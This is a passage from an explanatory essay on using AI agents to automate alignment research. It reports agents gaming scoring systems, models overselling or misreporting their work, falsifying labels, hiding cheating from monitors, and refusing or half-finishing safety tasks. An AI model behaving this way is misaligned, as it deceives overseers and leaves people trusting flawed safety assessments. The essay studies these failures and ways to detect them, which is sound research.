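The researchers tested two of the best methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed retuning of the settings but no changes to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Its code score was about double that of the best human-tuned method. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

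Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's.

Only one method was tried in production, and only once, so The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* goes a little too far in describing the results as having vanished there. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies, without room to reason. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work on, and such methods will often fail elsewhere. The April experiment therefore shows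 that agents can search very effectively for a method that works in one setting, but it is much weaker evidence that they can find one a company could use.

### From literature survey to leaderboard

The August experiment covered more ground. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, the technical name for the flattery in the example study. For each one they chose a small open model that showed the behaviour and had plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, as follows:

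1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey, with a recipe for each method they find.
2. Each research agent reads the survey and the current leaderboard, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up its favourite as a mini-paper.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that trains the model on text from the agent itself or from a larger model.
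4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models train.
5. A separate program scores the trained model. It keeps the held-out test under a user account that the agents cannot read.
6. The score goes up on the forum and leaderboard with a copy of the code, and the agent starts a new session with a file of notes on what it has tried.

The ban on copying from a stronger model matters because Claude is already much better behaved than the small models. Without the ban, an agent could have improved the small models just by having them imitate Claude, which would not have shown whether the agent could do research.

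The mini-paper has to explain the reasoning behind the method, cite at least five earlier works, and specify the training objective, the data and the settings. It contains no results, because the agent writes it before training starts. The system later publishes it unchanged beside the score, so the agent cannot invent a new rationale after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason. Another monitor compares the mini-paper with the code and rejects it if the two differ materially, or if the mini-paper omits something needed to repeat the work.

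Freezing the text prevents an agent from changing its account of a method, but it doesn't restrict the choice of which method to report. The agents tried about 150 methods for most of the ten failures.

### Why the score is a geometric mean

Chen and colleagues scored each failure on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

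share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

In the flattery study, the chatbot kept 85% of its correct answers when a user disagreed. If training raised that to 94%, it would close 60% of the gap to 100%, or 9 of 15 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent cannot score well by mastering the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. Uneven progress also lowers the score. Shares of 90%, 50% and 10% have the same ordinary average as three shares of 50%, but their geometric mean is only 36%.

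The agents' best method for reducing sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about giving honest feedback and 33% on one about personal disputes, but its overall score was 26%. It must therefore have closed less than 10% on the remaining benchmark, which tests whether a model changes its answers to please the user. This is the behaviour in the flattery study.

Using several benchmarks was also essential for finding methods that generalise. In a side experiment on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, Chen and colleagues scored the agents on only one benchmark. The agents' best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks not used for scoring, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's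 refusals, had similar results.

### Results on ten failures

The agents made progress on every failure, though the amount varied widely.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success against the user's wishes | 96% |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its input | 79% |
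| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
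| Sycophancy | Gives in to what the user believes | 26% |

The small model would correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital when asked plainly, but would change its answer if the user offered a tip or had already stated something false. In the winning method for deception, the agent trained the model to give the same answer in both situations as when asked plainly. To stop the model from learning to contradict everything, the agent built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model could do well only by distinguishing between them.

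The research was competent but mostly not very original. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The best human idea for deception had the same core as the agent's method. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose only ideas that another model judged surprising, results on a separate behavioural audit improved greatly for power seeking but got worse for sycophancy.

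The methods passed several tests of generalisation. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains also persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The behavioural audit used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour and talks to the model being tested. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

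Petri is the test least affected by selection, because Chen and colleagues had used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to carry forward. But Petri is also limited, because a Claude model both conducted the conversations and judged them.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a relevant paper. These researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen's team then implemented each idea faithfully and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

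The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best of seven human ideas closed 10%. Each agent used about $4 of AI inference an hour, so five would have spent around $130 in 6.4 hours, not counting the GPUs. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so one idea could cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the human time needed to check the output.

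But the people never saw a score and could not revise their plans after submitting them, while the agents revised their methods after every result. The geometric mean especially penalizes untested ideas, because one overlooked flaw can leave a benchmark unimproved and reduce the total score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

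The timing suggests that this feedback accounts for much of the agents' advantage. They beat the best human idea immediately on only one failure, reward hacking, and needed between 2.8 and 14.5 hours of trial and error on the others. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents averaged 85% across several runs, while the six human proposals averaged 20%. Yet the best agent method scored only 20% higher than the best human proposal, so at least one person came fairly close without running anything. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer one would give people the same GPUs and the same roughly 150 attempts.

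The number of attempts also inflates the agents' scores. Suppose all 150 methods really closed 50% of the gap, and random error typically moved each measurement by 5 points. The best score would probably be around 63%, and a researcher who reported only that result would overstate the method's quality by 13 points. This example only illustrates the problem, because the real methods differed in quality. Chen and colleagues do not estimate the size of the bias.

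On Petri's scale, where 10 is the worst, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced that to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved most of the improvement in behaviour, and some of the differences in rank at the top may have been noise. Because they tested only four methods on each of two failures, Chen and colleagues leave the question open.

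The most surprising result is that 30 new runs started from human proposals did only about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, because within about 20 attempts they had converged on the same kind of method. In the April experiment, by contrast, different starting points helped a lot. One possible reason is that the August agents all started from a shared literature survey, which the April agents did not have.

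### What the capability check could miss

A model that refuses every request will never help a criminal but is useless, so Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They disqualified a method for damaging these abilities only if its whole 95% confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the measurement) lay below the original model's.

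Those intervals are wide because each test has 200 or 300 questions. The team estimates that a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for the winning methods on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points for the method that nearly eliminated reward hacking.

The check was too coarse to rule out chance for any one of these ten drops. But if training had no effect on instruction-following, each result would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The methods therefore very probably made instruction-following worse.

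The paper's wording changed accordingly. The first version was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability". The later version dropped "reliably" from the title, changed the claim to "largely preserving", and specified that the human researchers had proposed "one-shot" methods.

The team used stricter checks in two longer runs, in which twelve agents spent a week improving much larger models on ten safety measures at once. The agents often raised their scores by making the model refuse more requests. In the run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best submission that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined safety scale. Another scored 48.0, but the team rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had this fault. The team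 caught it only because they had foreseen the problem and written a test for it.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Most of the August work used a strong AI to improve weak ones. The plan that Leike and Carlsmith describe needs weaker AIs to improve stronger ones, and Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a broad index of benchmarks (158 against 156). The early version had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

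Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods. It had to improve all ten behaviours without making any of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

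This result is more encouraging than April's failed transfer to Sonnet 4, because the model is production-grade and the effect is large. But the closeness of the two scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sonnet selected its data using the same audit that produced the 65%, so that figure has the same upward bias as any other winning score. Anthropic calls the data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but production training has to deal with many behaviours outside the ten, such as political bias. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) that can follow. Two points on a capability index is also small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

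### Cheating

Agents tried to game the scoring in both experiments. In the April experiment, they used methods that none of the researchers had predicted, and found new ones after the team tried to block those. Anthropic detected and disqualified those entries.

In August, a monitor read the full record of each method after the run, including the agent's written reasoning, and another model reviewed anything suspicious. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. One of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

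The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, though future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score could interfere with the evaluation. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, so outside researchers can at least repeat the work on the open models.

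### Comparable work elsewhere

The other leading companies have published less on this. OpenAI's September report on its research agents contains no alignment experiment like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes tools that automate parts of alignment research. One set of agents compares a model before and after training and quickly shows safety researchers how its behaviour has changed. Another tool, Gram, audits models for a tendency to sabotage and investigates the causes of what it finds. The summary includes no agent that carries out a whole alignment project.

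Academic groups have tested agents on research that is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had done very well in Anthropic's August experiment. The agent had six days, $3,000 of AI credit and access to GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

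The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed sensible directions, similar to the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they responded by adding caveats to their findings instead.

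The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings, so the cause was probably not a quirk of one model or its software. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. For now, the contrast between the two uses of Opus 4.8 supports the warning from Bowkis and colleagues that success on measurable tasks may not extend to tasks that need judgement.

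Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, falls somewhere in between. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. An agent has to find the feature that corresponds to a concept, then check its guess by changing the feature and watching the model's output. Agents fell well short of the expert baseline.

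*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published at the end of October, reports that agents also did poorly at locating reward hacks in research, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to have agents monitor one another. The paper found that people still played a pivotal role when agents created benchmarks, particularly in coming up with the ideas. This is consistent with the August finding that human ideas made no difference, because people in Anthropic's experiment had already decided which ten failures to study and how to measure them before any agent started work. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested agents on that earlier part of the job.

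## How errors survive in AI-produced safety research

In Anthropic's experiments a program could score every attempt, but such research ultimately helps people decide whether a new AI system is safe to use, and no program can score that decision. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), including Geoffrey Irving, argue that AI agents could do the research behind that decision without intending to deceive anyone and still lead people to deploy a dangerous system.

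In one plan for aligning superintelligence, each generation of AI helps to align a slightly more capable one. Researchers confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, then work with it to align Agent 1 and gather evidence about it. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, Agent 1 joins the team that works on Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The estimates also have to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems with an estimate of 1% is scheming.

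Bowkis and colleagues study a way the plan could fail without anyone noticing. The research looks convincing but contains a serious error, the assessment comes out reassuring, and people confidently deploy a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues set aside two other possible failures. Agent 0 could be scheming after all and sabotage the work, or nobody could find a way to align the next agent, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

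### Tasks that people judge badly

People judge some fuzzy tasks well, even without clear criteria. Almost everyone can recognise a photograph of a bus, though few could write down exactly what makes it one, so their answers can train an AI reliably. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more judges helps if their mistakes are only random, but it helps much less if they all tend to be wrong in the same direction.

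Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers cannot safely put a superhuman system in a position to cause a catastrophe and wait to see whether it does. Instead, they use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, or experiments on small models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how much the proxy reveals about the real system. Experts could easily agree on what the flattery study's 15% implies for a much more capable chatbot and still be wrong.

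In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed, with little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. Physicists corrected the error because they kept testing their ideas. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment it might come too late, because the real test of an overoptimistic assessment of a system is to deploy it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a forum post, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to collect.

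This step of the argument assumes that people might not get a chance to learn from the first serious error. So far developers have been able to learn from their mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, says that OpenAI imposed stricter controls on training and evaluation after a security incident involving earlier models and the AI company Hugging Face. Alignment researchers would keep getting such feedback as long as people could survive the damage misaligned systems caused and trace it to its source.

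### Errors in a single study

Suppose people train a research agent by rating its work, and they all give high ratings to work with a particular flaw. The agent learns to produce work with that flaw, and reviewers who make the same mistake as the raters then approve it.

Errors can go unnoticed at many points, even in research that looks well defined. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might provoke them, interpret the transcripts and decide what to report. Each of these choices seems too minor to debate, but together they determine whether the study finds a problem.

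The consequences grow as agents take over more of the work. Early on, people choose the targets and assemble the safety assessment themselves, so they make most of the important fuzzy judgements. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will later invent new measures and research programmes and write the assessments too, while people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. A flaw in a measure invented by an agent would then affect every study that used it. Anthropic's April agents tried to raise a measure that people had devised, called the performance gap recovered. If an agent had devised it, reviewers would have had to check both whether the agents had raised it and whether it was worth raising.

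### Errors in combining studies

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. This happens when studies share a weakness and someone counts them as independent.

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but give no numbers. The following figures are purely illustrative. Before reading the papers, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper is reassuring, and each was three times likelier to come out that way if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, each one divides the odds of scheming by three:

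odds after ten papers = 1 to (4 × 3¹⁰) = 1 to 236,196

The company concludes that the chance of scheming is about 4 in a million.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and that there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, the papers are uninformative and would look reassuring even for a scheming agent. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that an agent that is not scheming always gets reassuring papers. The chance that a scheming agent gets ten of them is then

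0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10002

Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agent is scheming:

(0.2 × 0.10002) / (0.2 × 0.10002 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024

The answer is about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times as high as before. The same formulas show what happens with fewer or more papers.

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
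|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After about five papers, more of the same kind add almost nothing. A single study that tested the assumption and cut the chance that it was false from 10% to 1% would do far more, lowering the chance of scheming to about 0.25%. A company that measured progress by counting reassuring papers would have little reason to run that study.

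Bowkis and colleagues give the persona selection model as an example of a shared assumption. This is roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. A reader who knew that all ten papers depended on it could allow for this. Other dependencies are harder to see, since papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair of them is independent. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. For example, many papers might disregard gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If a new agent learned to do it, the conclusions of all those papers would fail together.

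A company could simplify the connections by relying on a few key papers, but then it would have to trust whoever chose them, possibly another agent. It could also draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram used in safety-case engineering to show which pieces of evidence depend on which. That would help with the dependencies people had thought of. In the example, the whole result depends on the 10% chance that the assumption is false, which a real company would have to guess.

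### Why AI's errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also share assumptions and misjudge evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse with AI.

One reason errors survive is that training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people. This removes the errors that judges notice but leaves the ones they miss. Human scientists also want approval from reviewers, but years of peer review shape a person much less directly than training shapes a model.

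Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not think to check for them. For example, an agent building a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also sometimes identify who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a test could be recognizable as a test in ways no reviewer would look for.

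Outputs from copies of one model are likely to be more correlated than the work of different people. The copies share their weights (the numbers set by training), their training data and any bias in the system that rewarded them. Asking a thousand copies to check a result is therefore likely to provide less independent evidence than asking a thousand scientists. In one small example, Anthropic's August agents kept converging on one kind of method.

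As the volume of research grows, weaknesses shared between papers become harder to trace. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a weakness, while a thousand form 499,500. Reviewers with more to read are also likely to hurry and to trust the AI.

Finally, a safety solution for superintelligence might depend on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because they use concepts no person has or rules of thumb drawn from vast amounts of data. Even careful reviewers, who can find mistakes unlike those people make once they know where to look, cannot find a mistake in an argument they do not understand.

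Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Copies of a model obviously share weights, and agents write faster than people. Nobody has yet had to rely on an alignment argument beyond human understanding, so that reason is a prediction. The paper also does not account for some advantages of agents. Researchers can rerun an agent with one thing changed or search the full record of what it did, and they can do neither with a human colleague.

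### What models already misreport

The most detailed account of how current agents mislead their users comes from Ryan Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult projects, often with agents running unattended for a long time. They oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while saying they had finished. On very hard tasks they often cheated and did not make this clear. He writes that he would call a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest". (He also discloses that Opus 4.6 helped write the post, more than is usual for him.)

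When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to replicate a published experiment and extend it, the model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. In another project, agents built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but put the answer to an intermediate step in the question. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

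Other AIs often failed to catch such problems. Greenblatt had several agents try to raise a score, then had another model merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating, but the merging model didn't flag it. Greenblatt wasted time combining and tuning the approaches before he asked the model about it, and it immediately confirmed the cheating. AI reviewers did better when he told them which kind of cheating to look for, but even then a persuasive write-up sometimes fooled them. Runs that cheated tended to accomplish less but look better to reviewers, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor measure of progress.

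Greenblatt's evidence is his own experience with unusually demanding uses of two models, and he admits that he often cannot tell misalignment from lack of ability. He doubts that the models were pursuing a hidden plan, and attributes their behavior to training that rewarded them for appearing to succeed on tasks that were hard to grade. In the discussion of his post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to its mood but not to any of its particular claims.

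Tests by the companies show the same tendency. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 4.7, unless told not to, tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that had no honest solution. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. These tests were designed to provoke cheating, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. UK AISI found lower rates in its cybersecurity tests, where an honest solution exists. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models broke the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

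Newer models cheat and misreport their work less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding tasks, against 45% for Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a larger improvement from Claude Fable 5's system card. Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. On coding tasks that OpenAI picked to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

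OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour, most often overstated confidence or success, in 13.62% of Astra's attempts and 19.46% of Sol's.

The test closest to safety research is one by Apollo Research, which gave the models a simulated research task on AI welfare that included labelling data. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or held back corrections. But in more than 40% of samples across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

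An assessment with fewer errors may be no safer if the remaining errors are harder to detect. OpenAI found that monitors reading Astra's written reasoning were worse at telling what the model had done than monitors reading Sol's. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas Sol had more openly described bypassing the rule. Bowkis and colleagues had written in May that misalignment in current models was often easy to catch, partly because models tended to state their intentions in their reasoning. By September this was less true, which is consistent with their prediction that errors will get harder to spot. But it is weak evidence for that prediction, because most of the drop in monitor performance came from Astra's reasoning usually being shorter, and monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than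 with Sol.

Greenblatt's April 2026 forecast fits this mixed evidence so far. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using AI, and about 45% likely that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and checking an answer may be little easier than producing it. He expects safety research to suffer more than capability research as companies fix the versions of the problem that annoy their customers.

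### Refusing to help

An agent can also leave gaps in the evidence by refusing to do the research. UK AISI has tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, giving them safety tasks and, for comparison, ordinary tasks such as improving a model's mathematics. Both kinds included a threat to replace the model, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of the research's purpose. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the safety tasks. They objected to the direction or scope of the research, or to being involved in their own training.

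Later models rarely refused. In April 2026, UK AISI reported near-zero refusal rates for Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, and it found very few refusals when it tested GPT-6 Astra. However, Kirk, Souly and colleagues reported in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* that all four Claude models in the April tests sometimes completed only part of a task.

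When an AI agent refuses a task, the researcher notices and can give it to another model or do it by hand. A half-finished study that the agent presents as complete is more dangerous because the researcher may not notice the problem. A refusal with an invented justification could also mislead people. Greenblatt had heard that an earlier Anthropic model made up bad reasons why a line of safety research was unhelpful, but he could not reproduce this in a quick test of Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

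### Slop as a route to disaster

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), before agents could do much research. He discusses John Wentworth's claim that the typical path to catastrophe is slop rather than scheming. In Wentworth's scenario, a company's alignment team asks an early AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first glance. The team has only worked on weaker systems, and it cannot test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. It adopts the false solution, lets AI continue to improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

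Demski's evidence came from mathematics. When he asked models for new proofs, they gave plausible arguments in which one step assumed the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him, and he took longer to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, and Demski noted that people can ask for a proof that a computer can check. His broader claim concerns work with no such check. He thought that models strongly favored being convincing over being correct when they could not be both, and that training was encouraging this.

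In the discussion of *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski argued that developers can quickly test whether an idea improves a model now, but not what its long-term effects will be. They discard ideas that fail the quick test, so the bad ideas that survive are the ones that seem to work at first. Demski was answering a commenter who argued that an AI that produces slop is weak and will never become dangerous, because if its ideas for safety do not work, its ideas for improving itself should not work either.

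Demski had watched a developer try an AI tool that built whole applications. After a few simple examples the developer thought it was like magic, but he was disappointed within hours, because the tool worked best on the kind of examples people try first. Demski expects that with better tools, disappointment will take days, then months or years. He compares their abilities to a landscape with cliffs, where an AI does very well on everything people can easily test and fails abruptly just beyond that.

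The commenter also argued that it hardly matters whether AI fails to solve alignment by producing slop or by saying "I don't know", since companies will build superintelligence anyway. Demski accepted that his position partly depends on "I don't know" being a much better answer than slop. It would be better only if companies listened to it. By treating a known failure as less worrying than an unnoticed one, Bowkis and colleagues also assume that companies would listen.

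Demski concluded that safety researchers should help make AI less prone to slop, even if this also made it more capable. Someone defending the idea suggested that it might bring forward the abilities useful for safety by three days for every day it brought forward the dangerous ones. A critic thought the ratio was one to one, because an AI needs to understand complicated subjects correctly to be either dangerous or useful. Nobody in the exchange had data on the ratio, and Demski called his argument conjectural.

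Overconfidence could have the same effect as slop. Hua argues in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that an early powerful AI with no bad intentions could be too sure of itself and build technology or institutions that seem safe but turn out disastrous. He considers overconfidence a more natural trait for an AI to acquire than fully deceptive scheming. He suggests training AI to seek the truth as a scientist would, and using forecasting as a test because forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong.

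### Replies to the argument

The most obvious objection is that people make all these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and claim only that AI's mistakes are likely to be harder to find. They do not measure how many errors survive review in AI safety research by people and by agents. Even if agents were worse, an assessment based on a lot of flawed research could still be better than one based on the little that people had time to do, provided that readers allowed for the flaws. A reader of the forum summary by Bowkis and colleagues complained that they treat research as engineering and leave out theories of science, including how researchers adapt to new problems and make discoveries by accident.

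Anthropic's more practical reply is to automate the tasks that people can measure. It contrasts the failures its August agents worked on, many of which already had public benchmarks, with hard-to-supervise problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. It considers work on the first kind comparatively safe to automate, and cites Bowkis and colleagues in support. Carlsmith would start with normal science for a similar reason.

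This reply holds for much useful work, but not for the final assessment. Someone still has to decide what a better score on a deception benchmark implies about a system that might recognise the benchmark, and how to combine that score with the rest of the evidence. A company could therefore automate only measurable tasks and still make the error in the table above.

Others hope that better training will give agents good judgement on tasks people cannot supervise. They argue that models already write well, which is a fuzzy task, so good judgement may also emerge as developers train them on a wider range of problems. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably tell good writing from bad, so the writing example does not show that training works where people's judgement is flawed.

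A more careful approach is to train an agent on a checkable task that resembles the one people care about. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict bad tests. And if people cannot judge the experiments it designs, they cannot confirm that the skill has carried over without a theory that predicts when it will, and no such theory exists yet.

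Scalable oversight instead breaks a difficult judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that some of the parts remain fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to the new agent. The second is combining the judgements on the parts into an overall judgement. Debate between two AIs usually treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so a judge can reject it by finding one faulty step. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and no existing method does this satisfactorily. Breaking up the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether they are.

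One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people could check a few studies instead of thousands. The agent's score would depend on how well a second agent, reading only the new studies, could predict the conclusions of the original research. However, because the score rewards agreement with those conclusions, an error that ran through all the original research could carry over into the new studies.

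### Testing the predictions

The argument's starting point has the strongest evidence. Models misreport their work, especially on hard tasks, and other models often fail to notice. The danger of treating connected evidence as independent follows from arithmetic. The rest is what Bowkis and colleagues predict, including that such errors will be harder to find in AI's safety research than in people's, will be large enough to reverse an assessment, and will survive extensive checks. They cite no case in which a company deployed a misaligned system because of errors like these.

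Researchers could test some of these predictions before anything depends on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge but a beginner cannot. The beginner stands in for humanity supervising a superior AI, and the expert knows the right answer. Researchers could also give an agent the notes and code from a research project that ended after the model's training cutoff, then compare the agent's continuation with what the original researchers found. They could also have agents forecast sets of related events, to test directly whether the agents can combine evidence that is not independent.

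A good result would be encouraging, but all these tests need tasks with known answers. People would still have to judge whether an agent that did well on them would do equally well on tasks where nobody knows the answer, and that judgement is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

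## What human review can and cannot check

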